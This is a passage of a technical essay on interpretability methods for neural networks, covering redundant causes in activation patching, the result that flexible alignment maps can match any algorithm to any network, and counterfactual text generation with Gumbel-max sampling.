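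Simple arithmetic would produce a pattern like this. Suppose that patching any of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so the 12 can be divided into four disjoint sets that each flip it. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven share at least two. The real effects were fairly close to additive, although patching a subset usually lowered the margin somewhat less than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. A confident answer may therefore have fewer disjoint subsets just because its margin is larger, even if the model computes it the same way as any other answer.

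These results come from at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen. Many of the 28 cases are the same question in different models, so they are not independent. The subsets are minimal only among the 12 selected neurons, and Yavuz didn't look for alternatives elsewhere in the model.

An answer may depend on many more neurons than the few that are enough to change it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths. Two-step answers may be easier to disrupt, since these models often get them wrong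 even without any changes.

The numbers are larger still on ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% amounts to 320 neurons in each layer for each word. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

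### Redundant causes

Yavuz could test every subset of neurons because there were only 12. Goodfire's 18 neurons have 262,144 subsets, and a whole model has far too many to test. Many researchers therefore change one component at a time and keep those that make a large enough difference. Mueller argues that this method goes wrong in two predictable ways.

Removing neurons one at a time can miss redundant causes, because the remaining causes compensate for the one removed. This can happen even when effects are a matter of degree. Suppose that either of two neurons can raise a third neuron's activation from 0 to 9, but that both together raise it only to 10. With both active, removing one lowers the activation by 1, and removing both lowers it by 10. A researcher who tests each neuron separately and ignores effects smaller than 2 would discard both, although nothing else activates the third.

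Mueller argues that missing even a few components matters in a search this large, because the omissions won't be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, tests of single components will systematically miss those kinds.

It is less clear how often this happens. The backup heads in GPT-2 take over only after other heads fail, so they are a case of preemption. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of several components often add up, in which case each makes a measurable difference and researchers can find it by testing it separately. Yavuz's results fit this description, since few pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. But Yavuz selected the neurons mainly for their individual effects, which would tend to exclude the redundant ones that concern Mueller. The three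 edges in GPT-2 that researchers could cut singly, but not in pairs, may be a better example of redundancy.

### Chains of dependence

The other problem is that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive. One event can depend on a second, and the second on a third, without the first depending on the third. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

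This is awkward for Lewis's treatment of preemption, which counts something as a cause if a chain of dependence connects it to the effect. This rule correctly counts switch A as a cause of the light when there is a backup relay, but it also counts the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival.

An early neuron in a network can have almost no effect on the output even though it strongly affects a middle neuron that strongly affects the output. This happens when the early neuron also triggers something that cancels the middle neuron's contribution. Dependence does carry through if the early component can give the middle one any of its possible values and every path from the early component to the output runs through the middle one. Single neurons and attention heads rarely meet these conditions. Every path does run through the complete running totals at the end of a layer, but they are too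 large a unit to explain much.

Mueller shows the practical consequences in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Given a list numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts that 4 comes next. Earlier researchers had found a circuit for this behaviour made of features, which are patterns of activation that a second network extracts because they are easier to interpret than neurons. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to it, so it was unclear how the model detected the sequence.

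Mueller reran the search, changing only the target from the model's output to this feature's activation. The new circuit contained earlier steps. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, features in the next detect sequences of numbers, and features in the one after that detect increasing sequences. A parallel route goes from features for commas in general to features for commas in lists of numbers. The new circuit also suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers rather than to every kind of ordered list.

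The example shows how much a circuit can leave out when every part has to affect the output directly. Unlike the hiker's case, it may not involve cancellation, because the early features' effects on the output may have been too small to count. Including everything that affects an intermediate step has a drawback too. The new circuit contained features for numbers in citations, which probably reflect the texts Mueller used more than how the model counts.

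### Changing several components at once

Mueller doesn't recommend giving up counterfactual tests. The proposed remedies are to:

- treat each link in a circuit as a claim about its two ends only, and keep some components that affect later components but not the output;
- use more varied texts, and check circuits on texts that differ from those used to find them;
- activate components that are normally inactive, as well as removing active ones;
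- test combinations of components, and develop methods for this on small networks with known redundancy.

The lamp example shows why activating components helps. If both parallel switches are closed, opening A changes nothing, but if both are open, closing A turns on the light, which shows that A can power it. In the series lamp, opening A when both switches are closed turns the light off, while closing A when both are open does nothing.

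Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, on which Mueller is a co-author, work out how these two tests are related. Write Y for the output, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The interaction between the switches is

Y(both closed) − Y(only A closed) − Y(only B closed) + Y(both open).

The effect of opening A when both switches are closed equals the effect of closing A when both are open, plus the interaction:

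| Wiring | Effect of opening A | Effect of closing A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parallel | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In a network, opening A corresponds to running the original prompt with one component's activation taken from a second prompt. Closing A corresponds to running the second prompt with that component's activation taken from the original. The two tests can rank components very differently. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, the two rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996. For naming the indirect object, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it differed more. In GPT-2 medium, it fell as low as 0.15.

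Interactions between components tend to be smaller when the prompts are similar. Researchers can therefore trust tests of single components more if they compare similar prompts, but the result then applies only to the small difference between those prompts.

When researchers patch several components together, the combined effect includes an interaction term for every subset of two or more. Twelve neurons have 4,083 such terms, which tests of single neurons can't measure. These terms can be large. Ablating all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small lowered the right name's lead by less than ablating only the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit. Some of the other 118 heads must therefore lower that lead once the circuit is ablated.

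Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a practical way to search for sets of components. They patch some attention heads while holding a random selection of later ones at their normal values, so that these can't compensate. They adapt this idea from Halpern's definition, which lets us hold the backup relay open while testing switch A. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, with nothing held fixed, the backup heads scored 0.74 and the heads that normally produce the answer scored only 0.14. With other heads held fixed, the backup heads scored 0.60 and the normal heads scored 1.16, which is the expected order.

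Their method learns which heads to select, to avoid trying every combination. It repeatedly draws sets of heads, patches them, and makes heads from sets with large effects more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large, to reveal joint effects, and then shrink to separate the heads that matter from the rest. The researchers judged the resulting circuits partly by how much removing them damaged the task, minus the average damage to other tasks. This measure would penalise a group like the one in Yavuz's first study if its steady signal also supported other tasks.

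Across five tasks in three models, the method did better on these measures than common approximations that score each head separately. It did at least as well as testing every head individually, and the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. But it produces a single ranking, and researchers take the top heads as the circuit. If two disjoint sets of heads could each produce the behaviour, the ranking would not show that they were alternatives.

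## How any algorithm can be matched to any network

The circuits in the last two cases consisted of neurons, attention heads and the connections between them. But a network may spread one piece of information over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold X + Y and X − Y. Neither holds X alone, and changing only one of them alters both X and Y. But half their sum is X and half their difference is Y, so a researcher can change X by itself by working with these combinations.

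Recombining neurons may give researchers too much freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm for its task if researchers can recombine neurons in any way.

### Matching interventions through a map

Causal abstraction, the theory behind this kind of matching, treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, with the network much more detailed. The network implements the algorithm if some map between their states makes interventions on one match interventions on the other.

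The alignment map re-expresses a layer's activations as an equal number of new coordinates. It must be reversible, so that we can recover the activations from the coordinates. We assign each of the algorithm's intermediate variables its own coordinates, and an interchange intervention replaces these coordinates instead of whole neurons. We apply the map to the layer's activations on two inputs, the base and the source, and replace the variable's coordinates in the base with the source's. We then undo the map and run the remaining layers on the result.

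Researchers usually find the map by training it. In distributed alignment search, they keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of inputs.

The result depends on which maps are allowed. The strictest map leaves the neurons as they are, so each variable needs its own group of neurons. A linear map makes each coordinate a weighted sum of neurons, as in the example with X and Y. An unrestricted map can be any reversible function. In practice, researchers use a second, reversible neural network and add layers to make it more flexible.

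Most researchers use linear maps, often only rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require the maps to be linear. This choice reflects the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information along directions in activation space.

### One network that matches two algorithms

A small example shows what a flexible map can do. A network receives four inputs, A, B, C and D, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the number of ones is even. Its last hidden layer has two neurons. One holds the answer, and the other holds the code 8A + 4B + 2C + D, which is different for each of the 16 possible inputs. The output copies the answer neuron and does not depend on the code.

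Two other algorithms give the same outputs. The first checks whether A = B and whether C = D, then checks whether the two results match. The second does the same with A = C and B = D. They contradict each other as complete accounts of how the network gets its answer, and both are false because the network only counts.

To match the first algorithm, we keep the code number as one coordinate. The other coordinate is true if the answer neuron agrees with the truth value of C = D, which we can read off the code, and false otherwise. In an ordinary run, it is true exactly when A = B. To match the second algorithm, we use B = D in place of C = D, and the coordinate is then true exactly when A = C.

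Take 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 1 as the source:

| | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Value taken from the source | A = B is true | A = C is false |
| Value for the other pair in the base | C = D is true | B = D is true |
| Algorithm's output after the swap | 1 | 0 |
| Answer neuron after undoing the map | 1 | 0 |
| Network's output | 1 | 0 |

The network matches both algorithms here for all 256 choices of base and source, so each algorithm has an IIA of 100%. No linear map would give a perfect match with either.

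The map from the coordinates back to the neurons, rather than the network, carries out the last step of the first algorithm. To undo the first map, it has to look up in the code whether C = D, compare this with the swapped value, and write the result into the answer neuron.

More swaps would not help us choose between the algorithms. In the small XOR network with two hidden neurons, an interchange intervention could rule out the copying algorithm because both algorithms had to predict the effect of the same change to the same neuron. Here each algorithm has its own map, so the same base and source lead to different changes in the network, and the algorithms never make conflicting predictions about the same change.

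### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem extends this trick to networks and algorithms in general. It makes five assumptions:

- We could list all the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and for digital images.
- Every hidden layer keeps distinct inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
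- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training if their activations have unlimited precision. They also tested a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. Without these results, the assumption may look the least plausible, since a network could easily discard information it doesn't need.

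The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Ordinary inputs produce a list of activation settings, and the map gives each setting a unique number in every coordinate. There are always enough numbers, because a coordinate can be any real number and there are more real numbers than places on an endless list. Any one coordinate then identifies the input, which determines the value of the algorithm's variable.

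A swap combines coordinates from different inputs, so their serial numbers no longer match. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can send it to any activation setting that the network doesn't otherwise use. The serial numbers together determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, so the map sends the combination to an unused setting that makes the later layers produce that output. In the counting network, the code is the serial number, and the unused settings are those in which the answer neuron holds the wrong answer for the code beside it.

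The theorem establishes that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. The proof also relies on infinitely many unused settings, which a real computer can't supply because it stores numbers with limited precision. Experiments are needed to determine whether the problem arises in practice.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The first experiments used an equality task like the one above, but with four objects, each a list of four numbers. The network has to decide whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". Sutter and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons to do this almost perfectly.

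With linear maps, the algorithm that compares each pair matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well. A researcher might conclude that the network compares each pair in its early layers and has discarded the results by the third. With flexible maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the network makes the comparisons.

They then tested untrained networks with random weights. The most flexible map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they don't solve the task. But every test run included a swap, through which the map could change the output.

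The other main experiment used the indirect-object task and the Pythia language models. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other person's name. With flexible maps, its IIA was 100% on untrained models of every size. After training, it still matched the two smallest models, though less closely, and these models never learned the task.

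Training affected how flexible the map had to be. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained.

The maps also worked on sentences that the researchers had not used to train them, so they had not just memorised the right output for each sentence. But not every match succeeded. In the equality task, an algorithm that only copies the first object and does everything else at the end stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A flexible map trained on 1,000 examples could fit this algorithm to over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million examples it could not get above 55%. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, but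 it was probably too complicated for the map network to learn.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had a similar argument about when a physical object carries out a computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that a rock implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose a machine alternates between "on" and "off". The rock's exact physical condition changes from minute to minute. If we label its conditions in the first and third minutes "on" and those in the second and fourth "off", the rock has gone through the same states as the machine.

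David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must support counterfactuals, meaning that the object would still have followed the machine's rules if it had started in a different state. The labels describe only what the rock did, so they don't establish this. Chalmers also required that the machine's state have several components, each realised by a separate part of the object, and that the parts affect one another as the components do.

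Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. The flexible maps meet the counterfactual requirement that rules out the rock. After every swap, the counting network gives the output that each algorithm requires, even when the swap puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

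Chalmers's demand for separate parts has more force, but it depends on what counts as a part. On paper, the coordinate for "A = B" is separate from the code number, but no separate piece of the network holds it. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) make the difficulty precise in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*. Two variables, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1, can be described with new coordinates, Y1 = X1 xor X2 and Y2 = X2. Setting X1 to 0 then means copying Y2 into Y1, rather than setting one part to a fixed value.

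They start with coordinates divided into blocks, one for each of the algorithm's variables. They prove that only two kinds of change, alone or together, are guaranteed to preserve every match of this form: recoding each block separately, and moving coordinates to new positions. The maps for the counting network fail this standard if we start from its two neurons, because setting "A = B" to true means copying the truth value of C = D into the answer neuron. But the harmless combination of X + Y and X − Y also fails, because if we set X to 0 and keep Y, each neuron's new value depends on the current value of Y. The standard is useful only after someone has chosen the starting coordinates, and people disagree about that choice.

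### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to go back to linear maps. One argument for this is that later layers can easily use information stored along a direction, since each neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Linear maps have also been enough in many studies. Geiger and colleagues report that the equality algorithm matched a trained network after a rotation, although it did not match any groups of individual neurons.

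The best evidence comes from networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three conditions, P, Q and R, in which the right answer is "(P and Q) or (Q and R)". This is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)", but the intermediate steps are different. They trained networks to hold the intermediate steps of one version in the second layer, then tested both versions there:

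| Version the network learned | IIA of that version, linear map | IIA of the other version, linear map | IIA of both, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, and flexible maps couldn't. But the researchers had trained the networks to store each step in its own neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map.

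Networks that learn without such help may store information in other ways. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, uses a linear map but mentions schemes in which a feature corresponds to an angle or a magnitude. Small networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol's position as a magnitude. Geiger and colleagues knew of no demonstration that a large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find such a variable.

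Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" with singular subjects and "are" with plural ones. They then imagine adding a neuron that is −1 for men and +1 for women and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose the model writes "is" when a certain signal is negative and "are" when it is positive, and that the signal is −0.5 for any singular subject. We use the sum and difference of the signal and the new neuron as coordinates. If we replace the sum in a sentence about a man with the sum from a sentence about a woman, it rises by 2. Undoing the map splits this rise equally between the signal and the neuron, so the signal goes from −0.5 to +0.5. The model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are", as if it used the subject's gender to choose the verb.

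Ordinary runs would show that this particular algorithm is false, since the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". But the same researchers also found such features, which they call parasite features, in two actual tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map therefore removes many false matches, but a high IIA with a linear map still does not prove that the network uses the variable.

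### Charging for the map's complexity

Researchers could allow flexible maps but penalise complexity, so that a match through a simple map counts for more than one through a complicated map. The Pythia results support this idea, because using an eight-layer map didn't distinguish the trained model from the untrained one, while using the simplest map that worked did.

It is hard to decide how heavily to penalise a complicated mapping between the algorithm and the network. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same problem with probes, because a complicated probe may learn the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one.

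In the counting network, penalising complicated maps could not distinguish the two pairing algorithms, because exchanging B and C turns one map into the other and so the maps are equally complicated. The penalty would still be useful, because it would favour the correct explanation, which is that this layer holds the finished answer and no map is needed.

### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that has only memorised its training data should fail on inputs that differ enough from that data. Sutter and colleagues tested this with the largest Pythia model by fitting the map on sentences with one set of names and testing it on sentences with another. The untrained version of the model no longer matched the algorithm, but the trained version still matched it perfectly with a flexible map and fairly well with a linear one.

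This is the most encouraging result for keeping flexible maps, but it doesn't hold for the equality task. The objects in that task are lists of random numbers, so practically every test input is new, yet untrained networks still reached over 80%. A map can do well on new inputs by learning to compare the objects itself, if the layer preserves enough information about them. Good results on new inputs therefore rule out memorisation, but they don't show whether the network or the map performs the computation.

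New kinds of input can also distinguish algorithms directly. The pairing algorithms no longer always agree if their inputs can be 0, 1 or 2. When A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 0 and 2, the first algorithm outputs 1 because A differs from B and C differs from D, but the second outputs 0 because A equals C while B differs from D. As with the templates in GPT-2, fewer explanations fit a wider set of inputs.

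Geiger and colleagues think this kind of prediction is the main purpose of such explanations. If a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by comparing each pair, we expect the child to succeed with pictures of arrows too. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

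### Asking what the network itself uses

The remaining reply is to require that the network use the information in question. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part could misrepresent the property.

In a weak sense, the counting network uses the coordinate for "A = B", because the coordinate carries the right information and changing it changes the output. In a stricter sense, the network uses the information only if some later part reads it without help from the map. Setting the code number to 0 in every run tests this. The output stays the same for all 16 inputs, so the network doesn't need information about which inputs are equal. This excludes both pairing algorithms. In a larger network, such an ablation could mislead us because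 other parts might compensate, but here the output has no connection to the code.

Geiger and colleagues do not include this stricter requirement in their definition of implementation. They are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets somebody control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that such a claim may be true but explain very little, and that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. For one fixed behaviour of one network, though, they find it hard to see what more anyone could demand. That seems too generous, because both maps allow perfect control of the counting network, whose behaviour is fixed, yet someone who believed either pairing algorithm would be wrong about how the network gets its answer.

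Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should claim less and should specify the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations they can't distinguish with the evidence. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. In a typical example, researchers show that changing some component alters the output, then call it "the" circuit. The comparison relied on how people usually understand verbs such as "encodes", so it doesn't show that researchers meant the stronger claims.

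Their distinction between a control handle and a variable that the network computes with fits the theorem well. In the counting network, one map lets us control the output as if the network compared A with B, and another lets us control it as if the network compared A with C. Both of these claims are true, but they conflict and become false when a researcher leaves out the map and claims that the network makes the comparison.

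## What a randomly sampled choice would otherwise have been

In the cases so far, researchers could find out what a network would have done by changing something and running it again. This is harder with text from a language model, because a separate program, the sampler, draws each word at random from the network's probabilities. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to name a colour, it answers "blue", and we want to know what it would have answered if the question had been worded differently. If we rerun it with the new wording, the sampler uses new random numbers, so we learn what the chatbot might say to the new question but not what it would have said on the original occasion.

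### Two models of one coin

The smallest example has a prompt X and an answer A, each 0 or 1, and an unseen fair coin U. In one causal model, A = U, so the prompt makes no difference. In the other, A = U XOR X, so the answer matches the coin when X is 0 and is its opposite when X is 1.

Under either model, A is 1 half the time, whichever prompt we observe or choose, so no experiment on X and A can distinguish the models. But suppose X was 0 and A was 1. Both models imply the coin was 1. If X had been 1 instead, A would still have been 1 under the first model but 0 under the second. The two models of the drug trial, in which half the patients in each arm survived, differed in the same way.

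### Three samplers for the same probabilities

Suppose a network gives words 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one prompt, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after another. The network received the first prompt, and the sampler drew word 1.

One common method, interval sampling, cuts the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per word, each as long as the word's probability. It then draws a random point on the line and picks the word whose interval contains it. In the order 1-2-3, the intervals are:

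| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Other prompt | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

The sampler drew word 1, so the point was below 0.5. If we keep the point and change the prompt, two-fifths of the points in that range give word 1 and the rest give word 2. The counterfactual probabilities of words 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

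In the order 1-3-2, word 3's interval at the other prompt runs from 0.2 to 0.7. Points between 0.2 and 0.5 now give word 3, so the counterfactual probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both orders give every word the right probability at each prompt, so no experiment on prompts and words could reveal which order the sampler uses.

Gumbel-max sampling doesn't put the words in any order. It draws a separate random number for each word from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. This is equivalent to a race in which each word gets a random delay from an exponential distribution. We divide each delay by the word's probability, and the shortest time wins. For example:

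| Word | Delay | Time at the first prompt | Time at the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4 | 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 | 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 |

With these delays, word 1 wins at the first prompt and word 2 wins at the second. If word 3's delay had been 1.5, word 1 would still have won at the first prompt, but word 3 would have won at the second.

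We get the counterfactual probabilities by averaging over all possible delays. Moving to the other prompt lengthens word 1's time but not the others', so whenever word 1 wins at the other prompt, it also wins at the first. It wins in 20% of all cases at the other prompt and 50% at the first, so if it won at the first, the probability that it would also have won at the other is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

For word 2, we can use a formula from Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*. If p and q are the probabilities at the two prompts, the chance that word i wins at both is

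1 / (1 + the sum, over the other words j, of the larger of p(j)/p(i) and q(j)/q(i)).

Word 2 wins at both prompts with probability 1 / (1 + 5/3 + 5/3), or about 0.23. It wins at the other prompt in 30% of all cases, so in about 7% of all cases it wins there but loses at the first prompt. Word 1 must have won at the first prompt in those cases, because moving to the other prompt helps word 3 more than word 2. The counterfactual probability of word 2 is therefore about 0.07 ÷ 0.5 = 0.14, and word 3 gets the remaining 0.46.

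### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag proposed Gumbel-max sampling as a causal model for medical questions in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). To check a treatment policy that a computer had learned from patient records, they wanted to work out which of the patients who died would have survived under it. Records can at best give the probability of each outcome after each treatment, so the answer also depends on an assumption about how chance selects an outcome.

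Interval sampling is an awkward assumption because the order of the outcomes is arbitrary and can lead to strange results. In Oberst and Sontag's example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another treatment would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the outcomes are ordered 1-2-3-4, a patient who had outcome 2 would have had outcome 3 under the other treatment, even though that treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

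They therefore proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, a different outcome j could have occurred instead only if the change multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. Gumbel-max sampling meets this condition because the random numbers stay the same, so j can replace i only if its probability has risen relative to i's.

In the coin example, the prompt doesn't change either answer's probability, so stability requires the answer to stay the same and selects A = U. For the drug trial, it selects the model in which the drug makes no difference to any patient. If the drug saved a quarter of the patients and killed another quarter, this model would be wrong, and the trial would not reveal the mistake. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone can't distinguish Gumbel-max from any other mechanism that gives the same probabilities.

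Such counterfactuals can still be useful for finding mistakes. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and evaluated a learned policy that was worse than the simulated doctors, although standard methods rated it better. The counterfactuals also overrated the policy, but they identified the patients, about 10%, who had died and whom the policy would supposedly have saved. For one of these patients, the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, because the model it came from did not include glucose.

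### What stability leaves open

Oberst and Sontag didn't know whether any general sampling method besides Gumbel-max was stable. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) showed that at least one other is. In the three-word case, word 1's probability fell, word 2's stayed the same and word 3's rose, so stability allows either word 2 or word 3 to replace word 1. For this pair of prompts, both interval orders and Gumbel-max satisfy stability.

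Haugh and Singal also argue that stability can allow outcomes it seems designed to exclude. Suppose untreated patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and treatment changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Consider a patient who had the better outcome without treatment. Even if doctors know that treatment never makes anyone worse off, stability allows this patient to have had the bad outcome with treatment, because the probability of the bad outcome stayed the same while the probability of the better one fell.

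They recommend calculating the highest and lowest answers possible under any mechanism consistent with the probabilities. Their main example is a patient who died of breast cancer after an insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court deciding whether the scans would have saved her should know how far the answer depends on an untestable assumption.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate such ranges much faster. To narrow them, they add a condition called counterfactual monotonicity. The outcome that occurred can't be less likely in the counterfactual case than the new probabilities make it, and a possible outcome that did not occur can't be more likely. For the three words, the ranges are:

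| Assumptions | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| Stability | 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Monotonicity excludes both interval orders here and allows Gumbel-max. But Gumbel-max can violate monotonicity in other cases. In one of Lally and colleagues' examples, it raises from 0.60 to 0.65 the probability of an outcome that could have occurred but didn't.

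One could instead prefer the sampler that most often keeps the word the same. Over all draws in the three-word case, the order 1-3-2 gives the same word at both prompts 70% of the time, the most any sampler can achieve. Gumbel-max does so 63% of the time and the order 1-2-3 only 40%. But Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single sampler achieves the maximum for every pair of distributions. They suggest choosing a sampler to suit the task, such as one that reduces the random error in an estimate of a treatment's effect. That is a good reason to use a sampler in a calculation, but it doesn't show that a patient's body works like that sampler.

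### Rewriting a text with the same random numbers

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built Gumbel-max sampling into two language models. One wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The next sentence was identical, but the story then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. The new name had changed the probabilities enough that the same random numbers selected different words.

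In a larger test, texts stayed closer to the originals when the researchers reused the random numbers than when they drew new ones. This was true of both Gumbel-max and interval sampling, but the texts changed more with interval sampling. How much of a text changes after a small edit therefore depends partly on the sampler.

The same caution applies to their test for bias. They had the models invent census records, then changed a person's sex and regenerated the later entries. In one model, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women. The average difference in income depends only on the network's probabilities, but the share of people whose income would have fallen also depends on the sampler.

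Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, start from a finished text and infer random numbers that could have produced it. They then generate text from an altered network with the same numbers. For example, they edited GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. In one sentence about the museum's founding, the city changed as intended, but so did the date and the founder. The edit also changed sentences that had nothing to do with the Louvre.

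Ravfogel and colleagues count these changes as side effects. With Gumbel-max, a word can change only if its probability has fallen relative to another's, so the edit must have affected more than the museum's location. But another sampler might have changed more or less of the text, so the size of the difference doesn't measure the side effects alone.

Ravfogel and colleagues note that Gumbel-max is the only possible choice if the sampler gives each word a fixed score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each, and picks the highest total. Psychologists and economists have long modelled human choices in this way. Ravfogel and colleagues say they rely mainly on this precedent, which doesn't establish how a particular chatbot draws its words. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) has since applied the method to generating alternative versions of student writing, using recovered noise to adjust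 how closely a new text resembles a reference text.

### Knowing the sampler and the seed

A computer usually generates its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If we know the sampler's code and the seed, we can find out what it would have chosen by changing the input and rerunning it with the same random numbers. In the coin example, we can keep U at 1, set X to 1 and see whether A is 1 or 0. In the three-word case, if the sampler uses the order 1-2-3 and its random point was 0.3, it would have chosen word 2 for the other prompt.

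We still have to decide which random numbers to use for which words. Chatzi and colleagues point out that if we give the model an edited opening and restart from the same seed, the random numbers that produced the first words of the original text will produce words further on. They instead saved the state of the random number generator at each word. This matches numbers to words by position, so if the new text contains an extra word early on, every later word gets a number that belonged to a different part of the sentence.

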